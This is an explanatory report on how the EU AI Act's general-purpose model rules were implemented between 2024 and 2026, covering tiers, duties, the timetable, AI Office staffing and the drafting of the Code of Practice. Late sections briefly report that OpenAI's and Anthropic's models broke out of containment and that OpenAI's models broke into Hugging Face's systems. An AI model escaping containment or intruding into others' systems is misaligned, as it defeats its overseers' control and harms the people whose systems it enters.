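# Implementing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, 2024 to 2026

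## What the AI Act asks of general-purpose models, and when

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products and services. It bans a few uses and closely regulates others, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. Chapter V places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build products on. The duties are heavier for companies whose models could cause harm on a large scale.

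A law like the AI Act can weaken after adoption even if no part of it is repealed. Officials may read its scope narrowly, deadlines may slip, or the supervisor may lack the engineers to check what companies tell it. The force of Chapter V depends on who the rules cover, what those companies must do, by when, who can compel them, and with what resources. The text the EU adopted in 2024 is fairly precise on all of these except resources.

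### Models and systems

A model is the trained component of an AI system, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A system is something a person can use. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, a model is an essential part of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a model in this sense, and ChatGPT, the chatbot that ran on it, was a system.

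The legal definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* page, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. It applies however the model reaches the market, including as a free download or through paid online access. The recitals add that a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) should normally qualify if it was trained on a large amount of data.

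Under the Act, a company's duties depend on whether it provides a model, a system, or both. A company that builds hiring software on another company's model is a downstream provider, responsible for the software under the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems. The model's developer is responsible for the model under Chapter V. A company that uses its own model in its own chatbot is responsible for both the model and the chatbot.

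The developer's duties start when it places the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Research and testing before that point fall outside the Act. The same duties apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

### How models came into the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by its use, from forbidden practices down to harmless ones. A model that can draft a poem, write code and assess a loan application does not fit anywhere in such a scheme. This gap became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to European Sources Online's chronology, the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on the proposal on 6 December 2022. The European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, and the three institutions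 began to negotiate a common text.

By the autumn of 2023 negotiators had made progress on a graduated scheme with stricter requirements for more powerful models, but the talks then nearly broke down. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, met resistance in November from Germany, France and Italy, which were under pressure from their own AI companies. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France were both developing large models and hoped to catch up with American rivals.

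In a joint paper, the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models, the term then in use for what the Act calls general-purpose models. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that companies could choose whether to sign up to a code, which would bind those that did. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, signatories would publish technical data sheets with information on their models, their intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first.

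Germany, France and Italy argued that risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology, so the law should regulate applications. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* gives this as the central principle of their paper. The governments also objected to writing "untested norms" into statute, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. This second objection had some weight, because in 2023 nobody had a settled method for measuring the dangers of a large model, and a detailed statute might have required the wrong one.

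The first argument is weaker. A company that builds hiring software on someone else's model usually cannot see the model's training data or test results, so it needs information from the developer to meet its own legal duties. In the Act's recitals, the European Union gave this reason for requiring developers to share documentation. Some dangers also carry over from the model into every product built on it. A model that can find and exploit software flaws can do so whether a bank or a games studio has built on it. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November 2023 to warn against leaving foundation models out of the law.

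The Commission proposed a compromise that, in Taylor Wessing's reading, kept the tiers but weakened the regulation overall. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. The three governments lost on the main point, since the duties are statutory and a breach can lead to a fine. Two features of the final text still look much like what they had asked for. Codes, which they wanted in place of legal duties, became the main way to show compliance with those duties. The power to fine starts a year after the duties do, which is close to "no sanctions at first". EU laws often phase in their provisions, so the resemblance on timing may be a coincidence. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

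### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

Chapter V has two tiers. The lower tier covers every general-purpose model, and the upper tier covers those "with systemic risk". According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, systemic risk means a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

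The models that belong in the upper tier may therefore change as the technology advances and society adapts to it. The European Commission acknowledged this in a set of questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). At the time, only a handful of companies made such models.

The recitals list the harms that lawmakers had in mind. These include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and disinformation. They also include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and loss of human control. The binding articles do not rank these harms, which left much room for argument about which of them a developer must study.

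*Article 51*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, says a model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. To make the first condition workable, lawmakers had the Act presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion of them. The count covers all computation used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning.

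Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, and the recitals call it only one of the relevant approximations. Its advantage is that developers reserve their computers months ahead and know roughly how much computation a training run will take, whereas the model's abilities show up only later, sometimes after release. But a developer with better algorithms can reach the same ability with less computation and stay under the threshold. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to change the threshold, or add benchmarks, when needed to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do so by a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months.

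Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. The two-week period can therefore start before training has finished. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if it does not substantiate its arguments well enough, the model stays in the upper tier.

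The Commission can also act without a notification. It may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. An annex gives the criteria:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of computation;
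- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks, degree of autonomy, and access to tools;
- reach, including the number of registered users.

The annex also contains a second, much less discussed numerical presumption, which concerns reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This alone does not put a model in the upper tier, but it gives the Commission a reason to look at a model that needed comparatively little computation but spread widely. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it gives new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of the models in the upper tier.

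### What every developer must do

Article 53 of the AI Act imposes four duties on every provider. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

The first duty is to keep technical documentation for the authorities. It must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices, where the training data came from and how the provider selected it, the computation used for training, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and hand it over on request. Providers don't have to submit it unprompted, so what the AI Office sees depends partly on what it requests.

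Model providers must also give downstream providers enough information to have a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. This file contains less than the one for the authorities. It covers the model's architecture, its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the data, but not computation or energy. Trade secret protection limits it further.

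The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under a 2019 directive, companies may copy works to extract patterns from text and data unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right. The policy must include a way to identify and respect these reservations. In the Act's recitals, the EU states that this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage from laxer copyright rules elsewhere. This is a broad claim about conduct outside Europe, but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding by themselves.

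Last, a provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office. This is the only one of the four documents that the public has a right to see. The recitals describe the summary as broad in scope but light on technical detail. It might name the main databases and archives and describe other sources in a short narrative. Copyright holders could use it to judge whether their work was probably used in training. The AI Office should check that the summary and the copyright policy exist, but it should not review the training data work by work.

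Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their model carries systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before they release a model. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers to the AI Office. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the law, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Having a representative inside the EU is especially useful to the AI Office because the most important providers it supervises are mostly in the United States and China.

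### What developers of the most capable models must add

Article 55 puts four further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. They must assess and mitigate EU-level systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. They must keep track of serious incidents, such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure that the model led to, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity, because someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the safeguards the developer placed around it.

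The article leaves a key term in each of these duties undefined. It does not define "adequate" protection or set a number of days for reporting an incident. Most importantly, it sets no level of risk at which a provider must hold a model back. A company could assess a risk, reduce it somewhat, release the model and reasonably argue that it had complied.

Providers also do not need permission to release a model. Providers of high-risk AI systems must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before they sell them. Chapter V has no equivalent for general-purpose models. Under the recitals, providers should evaluate a model "in particular" before it first reaches the market, but they carry out or commission the evaluation themselves and use the results to decide whether to release the model.

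### What codes of practice were for

Lawmakers left much of the detail to codes of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate these codes and aim for them to cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code should identify the types and sources of systemic risk, and set out how a provider assesses and manages them in proportion to their severity and probability. It should contain specific commitments, with performance indicators where appropriate, and signatories should report regularly on what they have done. The AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to take part in the drafting. Civil society organisations, academics, downstream providers and independent experts have a weaker role and "may support the process".

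Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European standards body publishes a harmonised standard on the subject, while other companies must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Companies therefore have an incentive to sign, because otherwise they must build their case from scratch and cannot know in advance what the Commission will accept.

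A company can cite a code of practice as evidence that it complies with the Act, but signing one gives less protection than following a harmonised standard. Only a standard brings a "presumption of conformity", which means the law treats the company as compliant with the obligations the standard covers.

The AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives, must assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. If no code was ready within twelve months of the Act's entry into force, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could instead write common rules that would bind every provider. Companies that wanted to avoid such rules had a reason to help produce a code that the AI Office could accept, which gave the AI Office some leverage over them during the drafting, at least in principle.

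### The original timetable

The European Union spread the application of the Act over three years from its entry into force. For general-purpose models, five dates mattered.

| Date | What the Act scheduled |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 May 2025 | Codes of practice are ready |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines |
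| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The schedule was meant to give companies three months to read the finished code and adjust to it before the duties began, and another year to settle in before anyone could penalise them. But nine months was a short time to write the world's first detailed rules for the most capable AI models, especially for a new office. A late code would shorten the companies' three months, because the duties would start on the same date regardless.

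Providers had to comply from August 2025, but by the European Commission's own account its enforcement powers were still to come. For the next year it could not fine providers, and it also lacked the powers to demand information, test models and require changes. Those powers are in a different chapter of the Act from the fines, and that chapter applied only from August 2026. A company that ignored its duties in the autumn of 2025 would have been breaking the law, but the Commission could have done little about it until the following summer.

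Providers had until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, while models released on or after that date had to comply from release. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, so many of the older models were likely to be obsolete before the 2027 deadline.

These dates were set in 2024. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act, although the Commission's online text as of 27 July 2026 shows no change to Articles 51, 52 or 53.

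### Who can compel, and with what

National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission has exclusive powers to enforce Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. It must entrust this work to the AI Office. A national authority that needs something from a model's developer for its own work can ask the Commission to act. Central enforcement spares companies from dealing with 27 different supervisors and prevents member states from competing to be the most lenient. However, if the Commission chooses not to act, nobody else can enforce Chapter V.

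From August 2026 the European Commission's powers range from requesting documents to withdrawing a model from the market, and it can fine providers. *Article 101* of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum for turnovers above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The maximum is higher, at 7% of turnover, for a company that engages in AI practices the Act bans outright.

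The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. It can also fine one that withholds information or supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model for testing, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. In setting the amount, the Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach and take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

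A fine of 3% would hurt a company that earns billions but would not threaten its existence, and a delay to a major release might well cost it more. The threat of withdrawal is stronger. To use it, the AI Office would need a case that holds up in court, and to build that case it would need people who can examine a frontier model and argue with the engineers who made it.

The AI Act does not set a headcount or budget for the AI Office. It lets the Commission appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate models. It also requires a review of whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, due by August 2028, two years after the power to fine begins. Until then, the size and skill of the AI Office depend largely on how much the Commission spends and whom it can hire.

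## The AI Office: set-up, staff and expertise

The Commission could set up the AI Office before the Act became law because it was only rearranging its own departments. An independent agency would have needed its own EU law. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the office with effect from 21 February 2024, three weeks before Parliament approved the Act's text.

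### A department, not an agency

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, and works under that department's annual management plan. It is not a "European Office" as defined in the EU's financial rules. An earlier draft had given it a separate budget line, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*, and at that stage the Commission had not decided how much autonomy the office would have. The final decision contains no budget figure. DG CONNECT had to draw officials from its existing staff, and the Digital Europe Programme, an existing EU fund, covers other staff and operating costs.

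The European Parliament had wanted a bigger body that would apply all of the EU's AI rules centrally, according to The Conservative's March 2024 commentary *EU Artificial Intelligence Office Is Established*.

The AI Office's place inside the Commission matters most when a case becomes politically difficult. The office investigates and helps prepare decisions, but the Commission takes them, and the Commission is a political body that also negotiates trade with the United States. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology, is the commissioner in charge. One adviser in her private office covers AI safety and enforcement along with the EU's platform laws, cloud computing and e-commerce, according to a Commission staff page.

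In the summer of 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". An independent agency would face the same threats, but its director would not work for the people who have to respond to them.

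The Google fine is also evidence that a supervisor inside the Commission can still penalise a large American company. It went through the same chain of political approval that a fine under the AI Act would need, at a time of growing American criticism. The greater risk is that the timing and size of a penalty become part of a bargain about something else.

A second tension is that the same managers at the AI Office both regulate the AI industry and promote it. Under the 2024 decision, the office must enforce the rules, but it must also support the faster development and roll-out of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness.

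### Units and leadership

The office began work in mid-June 2024. Lucilla Sioli, until then the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became its head, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). She had five units, whose work EUbusiness and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) described:

- Regulation and Compliance, under Kilian Gross, contributes to investigations and sanctions.
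- AI Safety, which had no head at the start, studies the systemic risks of the most capable models and ways to test for them.
- Excellence in AI and Robotics, under Cécile Huet, funds research and development.
- AI for Societal Good, under Martin Bailey, runs international projects in areas such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, under Małgorzata Nikowska, follows investment and encourages companies to adopt AI.

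By mid-2025 the AI Office had a sixth unit, for AI in health and life sciences, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Only the Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit supervise general-purpose models as a core task. The headline staff numbers don't show this because they cover the whole Office.

### How many people

In May 2024 the Commission said the AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it started work. The Office took about two years to reach that number. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff in early 2025. Later that year the total passed 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

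The figure of 140 appeared again in June 2026, this time as a count of actual staff, in Virkkunen's reply to a Polish member of Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models. She said the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

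| Date | Whole office | Safety and regulation staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (plan) | more than 140 | not given | Law Society of Ireland |
| Early 2025 | about 85 | about 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | more than 100 | not given | data.europa.eu |
| Later in 2025 | more than 125 | not given | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | more than 40 in safety | Pisonero Hernández |
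| July 2026 | 145 | 38 in safety, 34 in regulation | Soares |

In July 2026, about a quarter of the AI Office's staff worked on model safety and another quarter on regulation and compliance, according to figures a Commission official gave to Soares. The other half worked on research funding, innovation and other areas. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a count of 36 for the safety unit in the same week. Counts of the unit vary slightly, but not enough to affect the argument, and none suggests that it grew over the summer of 2026.

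Voss also compared the AI Office with Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. Early in 2025 the institute had over 150 staff, while about 30 people in Brussels were implementing the AI Act. He concluded that Britain alone had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight.

The five-to-one staff ratio compares two bodies that do different work. The British institute studies and tests models and has no AI law to enforce. The AI Office has to write guidance, answer companies' legal questions and build cases that can withstand a court challenge, so some of its 30 people were lawyers and policy officials. The gap in technical staff is therefore probably wider than five to one. However, the British institute depends on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models, whereas the Commission has been able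 to demand access to models on the EU market since August 2026.

### Recruitment and the long vacancies

The AI Office attracted some strong researchers. Transformer reports that the Commission hired 27 "technology specialists" for it in two rounds in 2024, and that the safety unit's first staff member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. The office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of 2025, which would have brought its staff to about 160. But it had 145 in July 2026, so either it hired fewer people than planned or departures offset much of the hiring.

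The AI Office competes with the developers of frontier models for people who can examine those models, and pay is part of the difficulty. EU staff rules set salaries by grade, so the Office cannot raise an offer to win over an engineer as a company would. Many of its jobs are also contract posts rather than permanent ones.

The two most important technical posts, head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser, stayed empty longest. The Commission filled the first only in December 2025, a year and a half after the office opened, when it chose Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). By then the Code of Practice was finished and providers' duties had applied for four months. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy, which is useful for running a unit in Brussels but is not a background in machine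 learning research. That made the scientific adviser post more important.

MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser among its own staff. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel, analysts at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued that this was a mistake. They said the adviser would influence whom the office hired and how it worked, and that good scientists would be reluctant to join an office without a well-qualified scientist at the top. They doubted that the Commission had an official with the right credentials.

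An outside search was also slow. Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still vacant in May 2025 despite dozens of applications, and the Commission said it would prefer a candidate from a European country. The Commission had reason to be careful, because in 2023 it had appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist for competition cases, and she withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from President Macron of France. The preference narrowed an already small field, because much of the relevant experience is in American companies.

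The post of Lead Scientific Advisor went to Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. The European Commission announced the appointment in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), days before the enforcement powers began and more than two years after the office opened. Abate works on verification and control, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Researchers in this field look for mathematical guarantees that a system, even one that behaves partly at random, will stay within set limits.

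Abate is the kind of outside scientist that Petropoulos and Reddel had asked for. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for a large language model, so much of the AI Office's daily work will be judging test results, which requires a different skill. As chief scientist, he shares the office's double mission, since his role also covers innovation and adoption.

### The scientific panel and the qualified alert

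The scientific panel gives the AI Office a second source of expertise, outside the Commission's hierarchy. The Commission selects the panel's members, who under Article 68 must have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise and be independent of any provider of AI systems or models.

The Commission announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The 60 members have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society. They serve for two years, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). About a sixth belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and Abate was one of them before he became adviser. At the same time, the Commission appointed a separate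 Advisory Forum of members from companies, universities and civil society to advise on wider questions such as technical standards.

Besides giving advice, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It may do so if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level;
- a model meets the conditions for the upper tier of the rules.

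The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then request information or evaluate the model, after informing the board of member-state representatives.

The Commission does not have to act on the panel's alerts, which limits the panel's power. Even so, the alerts partly make up for the AI Office's lack of independence. A commissioner who preferred to leave a large American company alone would have to disregard a reasoned warning from scientists the Commission itself had chosen, which would be awkward, especially if the warning became public.

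Providers' duties had applied for ten months before there was a scientific panel that could send an alert. No report of an alert had appeared by late November 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's work up to 23 November, does not mention any. Members had held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after incidents in which those companies' models had broken out of containment. At the November meeting, their first in person, they were still defining their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

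The absence of an alert reveals little about the models. The AI Office was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the most obvious cases, so an alert about those would have added nothing. An alert would be more useful for a risk that the office had missed or did not want to pursue, but the panel had met only a few times and was not yet well placed to find one.

### Outside help with testing

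The AI Office was meant to have help with its testing. Under the 2024 decision it works with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a group of Commission scientists who study the algorithms of online platforms. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports DG CONNECT. In spring 2026 Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. By October, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, were testing Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, alongside American and European ones, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

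Counts of the AI Office's staff leave out the technical staff at these bodies, so the EU's real capacity is somewhat larger than 38 people. How much larger is hard to judge, because ENISA and the research centre have other work. Private contractors could also help, but there are few of them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the AI Office's own safety unit. Many of these evaluators also work for the developers, which could make it awkward for them to work for the AI Office.

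### Too small and too slow?

Of critics' two complaints about the AI Office, the one that it is too small has more evidence behind it. Lawfare compares the office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which had more people and could draw on years of experience with competition cases. It also cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Voss had asked for more than 200 staff to implement the Act, and much sooner.

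Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that with only about 35 people on enforcement, the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers that develop the most capable models. This is also the best argument that the current staff could be enough, since a few dozen people who cannot watch a whole industry might still keep up with a handful of companies if they have little other work.

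The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts so that the AI Office could "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks". ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) presented these as an expansion already under way, but Soares explains that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* likewise forecast that about 40 contract posts would become available during 2027, across a safety unit and a regulation unit that together had 71 people. If all of these posts are filled and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people.

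Complaints about speed have come from more than one side. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July 2026, an association of small European technology companies called Europe's response "silence". Voss said in October that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). He is a political ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, so this was not routine opposition criticism.

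In response to such worries, Virkkunen said the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). That may be true, but it doesn't address Voss's complaint, which was about how the Commission applied the rules.

The European Commission says AI Office staff had held technical discussions with providers since August 2025, before they could compel anyone to answer. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, which is fast for a public authority. Its preparation was slower. The head of safety, the scientific adviser and the panel all arrived between December 2025 and July 2026, but they should have been in place before the duties started.

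Some of the new posts will go to work other than supervising models. In late 2025 the AI Office planned to hire 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement and partly to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus then made the office responsible for many AI systems built on their providers' own models. These include products such as chatbots, which far outnumber the models they run on.

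## How the Code of Practice was drafted

The AI Office had nine months from the Act's entry into force to get a Code of Practice written, and its safety unit had no head throughout. The Office asked independent experts to draft the Code and invited companies, campaigners, academics and copyright holders to comment. Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* explains that the Commission neither drafted the Code itself nor left providers to regulate themselves. The Code came out almost ten weeks late, after complaints from companies, campaigners and the American government.

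### Authors and participants

On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the AI Office called for participants and opened a public consultation on what the Code should contain. Only eligible stakeholders who signed up by 25 August could join the plenary, the full assembly of participants, according to EU Reporter. Nearly 1,000 people attended its first meeting, held online on 30 September. The European Commission announced that the consultation had received almost 430 submissions by then.

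The Commission kept using the figure of about 1,000 to describe the process, but the number of organisations was much smaller. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, puts it at nearly 400.

The AI Office set up four working groups, on these subjects:

- transparency and copyright;
- identifying and assessing systemic risks;
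- technical measures to reduce systemic risks;
- companies' internal governance of systemic risks.

Three of the four groups therefore worked only on the upper tier of the rules, which concerned a handful of companies.

Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the groups and wrote the drafts. The AI Office chose them for expertise, experience and independence, and sought a balance of countries and genders, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical measures. Nuria Oliver, a Spanish computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, co-chaired the first group. In practice they divided its work, and Peukert handled copyright.

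The chairs drafted the code, but others had some influence on the text. According to the European Commission's web page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office coordinated the discussions and documented the outcomes. The Office also added an information box to the second draft, pointing out that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggesting that some of the chairs' text on the subject might fit better in the Office's own guidelines.

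Outside consultants prepared meetings and collected questions. People who dealt with them told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting.

### From the first draft to the final text

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Call for participants and public consultation |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
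| 14 November 2024 | First draft, with written comments due by 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with written comments due by 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with written comments due by 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the Code |
| 3 July 2025 | Last plenary, with a presentation of the main changes |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |

The chairs based the first draft on the consultation and a workshop with model providers, according to the European Commission. They asked for written comments within two weeks (European Commission, *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*) and received 354 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The chairs also presented their work to the member states' representatives and to members of the European Parliament.

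In principle, participants could comment aloud at working group meetings. At the first meeting on transparency and copyright, on 21 November, pre-selected speakers from rights holders and technology companies briefly stated their positions, according to Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations. Other participants submitted questions through the online tool Slido and voted for the ones they liked. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions and that participants could not unmute themselves. An online meeting with hundreds of people needs some filter, but this one left almost no room for follow-up questions.

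Each draft also differed greatly from the one before. The first had 36 pages and the second 66. The chairs split the third into four documents, with 2 commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. The final Code has three chapters, each with its own authors. Anyone who had commented on a measure in one draft had to find it again in the next and had two to four weeks to respond.

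General feedback forms fell from about 230 on the second draft to about 160 on the third. Smaller organisations may have been running out of time, though some may have felt they had already made their point.

### Separate workshops for model providers

In addition to the plenary and the working groups, providers could attend workshops where they talked directly to the chairs. The AI Office held these workshops because providers are the main addressees of the Code, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The AI Office's schedule had reached a fourth round of workshops by late March 2025.

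The workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. To keep the other participants informed, the AI Office promised to write high-level minutes and share them with the whole plenary, and it repeated that promise in December.

The Act partly supports this arrangement, since it gives providers a stronger role in the drafting than civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the set-up could be seen as a compromise, because the Office had given providers direct access but had also included civil society, which it was not required to do. The chairs presumably also needed facts that only the companies had, such as what records they keep of their training data.

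### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation on 30 April 2025, two days before the legal deadline. They alleged that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had used them to weaken the Code. They drew on interviews with named and anonymous participants and on lobbying papers, including confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to member states and one in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

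The two groups also described a list of organisations invited to the provider workshops. Fifteen, nearly half, were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. About 350 other organisations in the process had no access to the workshops. Sources told the investigators that the AI Office never sent round the promised minutes.

Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told the groups at that point that only minor changes were possible.

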